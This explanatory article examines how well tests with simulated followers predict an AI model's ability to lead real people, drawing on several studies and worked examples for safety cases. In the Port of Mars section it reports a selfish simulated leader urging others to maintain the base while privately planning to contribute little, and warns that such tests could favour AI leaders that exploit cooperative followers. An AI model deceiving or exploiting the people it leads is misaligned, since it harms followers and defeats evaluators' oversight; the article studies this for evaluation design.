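Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs a shop in San Francisco for the startup Andon Labs and manages human workers there. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna had hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but forgotten it, and needed a reminder to look it up. This is only one case, but a short chat with simulated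 followers wouldn't create these problems, because the followers are never late and the leader has no policy from weeks ago to remember.

### When the leader and followers share a model

Followers that run on the same model as an AI leader might be unusually easy for it to lead. The leader and followers may interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way and fill gaps with the same assumptions. Copies of one model also tend to reach the same answer independently, so the followers would be less likely than people to challenge the leader's mistakes.

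An AI leader can still do poorly when its follower is the same model. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), people and GPT-5 directed the same follower, another copy of GPT-5, which drew animals by writing code. In each of 15 rounds, the instructor compared the latest drawing with a reference picture and explained what to change. Separate human judges rated the first drawings about equally, but the ratings then rose by 23% under human instructors and fell under GPT-5.

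GPT-5's instructions averaged 755 words and people's averaged 18, but limiting GPT-5 to 30 words or fewer didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 tended to describe the picture in detail, while people mostly named what needed fixing. The task depended on vision and had only one follower, so the result may not apply to a team that exchanges clues. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, it found no overall difference between the human-led and AI-led drawings and favored the AI-led ones in the early rounds, which gives researchers a reason not to have the same model both lead and score the work.

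Researchers can measure any advantage from sharing a model by testing two AI leaders with followers from both models. In this invented example, the scores are out of 100:

| Leader | Followers on model A | Followers on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 |
| Model B | 66 | 74 |

Model A scores 10 points higher with its own kind of follower, and model B scores 8 points higher with its own. Either figure alone could be misleading, because one model's followers may simply be easier for everyone. Averaging the two removes that difference:

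shared-model advantage = ((80 − 70) + (74 − 66)) ÷ 2 = 9 points

Without this comparison, a developer that tests its model with followers built on the same model could mistake those 9 points for leadership ability.

### Training against simulated people

A human leader comes to the test with habits learned from real people, but an AI leader may have practised thousands of times with simulated followers. It can learn quirks in their behaviour that real people don't share.

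Suh, Raj and colleagues (May 2026) tested this with AI assistants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small model, changing only the simulated users each copy practised with. In one version, a model simply played the user, while in another, the researchers first trained that model on messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Other language models scored the practice conversations, and the assistants learned to raise those scores.

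The table shows the assistants' scores out of 100 when tested with two kinds of simulated user. The researchers had trained the second kind on a separate set of real conversations, and no assistant had practised with it.

| Simulated users in the test | Before training | Trained with role-played users | Trained with users based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
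| Based on other real messages | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Then 283 people used pairs of the assistants for writing tasks and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with role-played users to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, so its 20-point improvement made no detectable difference to them. They preferred the assistant trained with more realistic users 58.1% of the time.

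The two trained assistants scored almost the same with role-played users, at 88.5 and 88.7, but people chose the second over the first 57.3% of the time. A leadership test could fail in the same way if two AI leaders had both learned to get top scores with simulated followers, because it could no longer show which of them people would work better with.

Giving the role-played users personas helped on a benchmark made from real conversations, but it didn't close the gap. Using a larger model to play them brought a significant gain only when that model was trained on real messages. Adding detail to a persona or switching to a newer model is therefore not a reliable fix. The assistants tested were small and helped individuals write rather than leading teams, so the size of the effect may differ for leaders. The risk is probably greatest when a developer trains and tests a model on the same simulated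 followers.

### AI leaders with only simulated players

*Port of Mars* is a game in which five settlers share a base on Mars. Each round, players divide their time between maintaining the base and collecting resources that earn them points. If too few do maintenance, the base collapses and nobody wins. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash play all five settlers, with prompts that made some more selfish than others.

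The base survived in 81% of runs without a leader, significantly more often than in recent games with people. The simulated players may have been too cooperative, or may have benefited from a planning meeting in every round.

The researchers then made one player the leader. When everyone knew who the leader was, the base survived in about 83% of games on average. When only the leader knew, or everyone but the leader knew, it survived in about 67%. Slumbers and colleagues see this as a sign that a recognised leader helps a group, as research on people also suggests. But groups with a recognised leader did barely better than groups with no leader.

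The study's most surprising result was that bases survived more often under selfish leaders than under altruistic ones. In one game, a selfish leader urged the others to put the base first while privately planning to contribute as little as possible. Simulated players may tolerate such behavior more than people, who might stop contributing once they noticed it. The study had human data on how different kinds of players behave, but none on leaders, so it can't show whether selfish leaders would also succeed with people. Anyone who used these games to choose an AI leader could end up with one that is good at exploiting cooperative followers.

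### Which way the errors run

A safety claim doesn't require an exact forecast. A developer may only want to show that a model can't lead people well enough to organise something harmful, and an imperfect test can support that claim if its errors all overstate the model's ability to lead.

If simulated followers are easier to lead than people, a model's success rate with them is an upper limit on its success rate with people. This limit is informative mainly when the rate is low. A model that succeeds with simulated followers 5% of the time would succeed with people at most 5% of the time, but one that succeeds with them 90% of the time could succeed with people anywhere from 0 to 90% of the time.

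If simulated followers are harder to lead than people, a model that succeeds with them 90% of the time would do at least as well with people, which is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. But a model that succeeds with them only 5% of the time might still lead people very well.

The trouble is that simulated followers are easier to lead in some respects and harder in others. Their excessive politeness and readiness to share information help a leader, while their safety refusals and indifference to pay do the opposite. The direction of the error can therefore change with the task, as in this invented example:

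| What the leader has to achieve | Success with people | Success with simulated followers |
|---|---|---|
| Get the team's information | 60% | 90% |
| Get the team to carry out a questionable order | 50% | 10% |
| Both, if the two are independent | 30% | 9% |

The simulated followers make the model look too capable on a task that only requires information, but too weak when the task also includes the order. A developer that treated 9% as the model's upper limit with people would be wrong by a factor of more than three.

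A test can make the followers as easy to lead as possible by using a model that never refuses and tells the leader everything it knows. If an AI leader fails even with these followers, that is good evidence it would also fail with people, provided the followers only have to pass on facts and carry out instructions. The evidence is weaker when followers can improve the plan, as some human followers did in the 249-leader experiment, because a capable human team may rescue a poor plan that obedient followers would simply carry out.

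Simulated followers might be easier to lead than people on average but harder for a leader that relies on sympathy or bonuses, which seem to affect people more than models. That leader would fail the test but succeed with people. A failed test therefore reliably predicts failure with people only if simulated followers are easier to lead for the particular behaviour and kind of leader being tested, and only results from human teams can establish that.

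### How to check a test of AI leaders

The check should give several AI leaders and several human leaders both kinds of team. If the concern is that a model could get people to follow questionable orders, the experiment could run as follows:

1. The researchers choose a harmless order that followers have a reason to refuse, such as giving up part of their own bonus to help the team.
2. They recruit human leaders and choose AI models from several developers. If possible, they include versions of the same model with and without training against simulated people.
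3. Each leader runs human teams and simulated teams, in random order and with different but equally difficult tasks. The simulated followers run on at least two models, so that every AI leader has some followers that don't share its own.
4. The researchers tell some human teams whether their leader is an AI and leave others uninformed, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the leadership.
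5. They score what the team did, such as how many followers gave up the money, and don't ask a model to judge the leader.

For each leader, the researchers then subtract the average score with human teams from the average with simulated teams. Suppose the results are:

| Leaders | Human teams | Simulated teams | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| AI | 55 | 80 | 25 |

Someone who had tested only human leaders would subtract 12 points from the AI leaders' simulated score of 80 and predict that they would score 68 with human followers, but they actually score 55. The simulated test also ranks the AI leaders above the human ones, although people follow the human leaders more often. Finding these errors requires testing both kinds of leader.

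The spread of the gaps matters as much as their average. Suppose ten tested AI models have an average gap of 25 points, with a standard deviation of 10. If the gaps follow a bell curve and the next model resembles the first ten, its gap has a 95% chance of falling between about 1 and 49 points. A model that scores 40 with simulated teams should then score no higher than about 39 with people, so a low score is reassuring. If the average were the same but the standard deviation were 15, the range would be from −11 to 61. The same model might then score 51 with people, so its simulated score could not be treated as an upper limit.

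Measuring one AI leader's gap is affordable. If luck affects the scores as much as it did in the 249-leader experiment, about 40 human teams of three followers each, or 120 people, would be enough to estimate a model's average score to within a quarter of a standard deviation. The same model can lead all 40 teams, whereas a human leader would tire long before the last one.

It is harder to show that the simulated test ranks AI leaders correctly, because there are few distinct models to compare. If ten models took both tests and their scores correlated at 0.67, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.91. Models from the same developer are also likely to be similar, so ten models would provide less evidence than ten independent leaders. For now, a safety case would do better to rely on measured gaps than on a claim that the ranking is correct.

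Researchers could start with existing data. Alsobay and colleagues published all 14,343 messages from their groups, along with GPT-4o's instructions and replies. Researchers could run the same facilitator with simulated groups and see whether they also share more facts without making better choices. This would be an easy way to test how simulated groups respond to an AI, though the AI would have no authority and give no orders. The test would need to be repeated for later models, especially if their developers had trained them with simulated people since the previous test.
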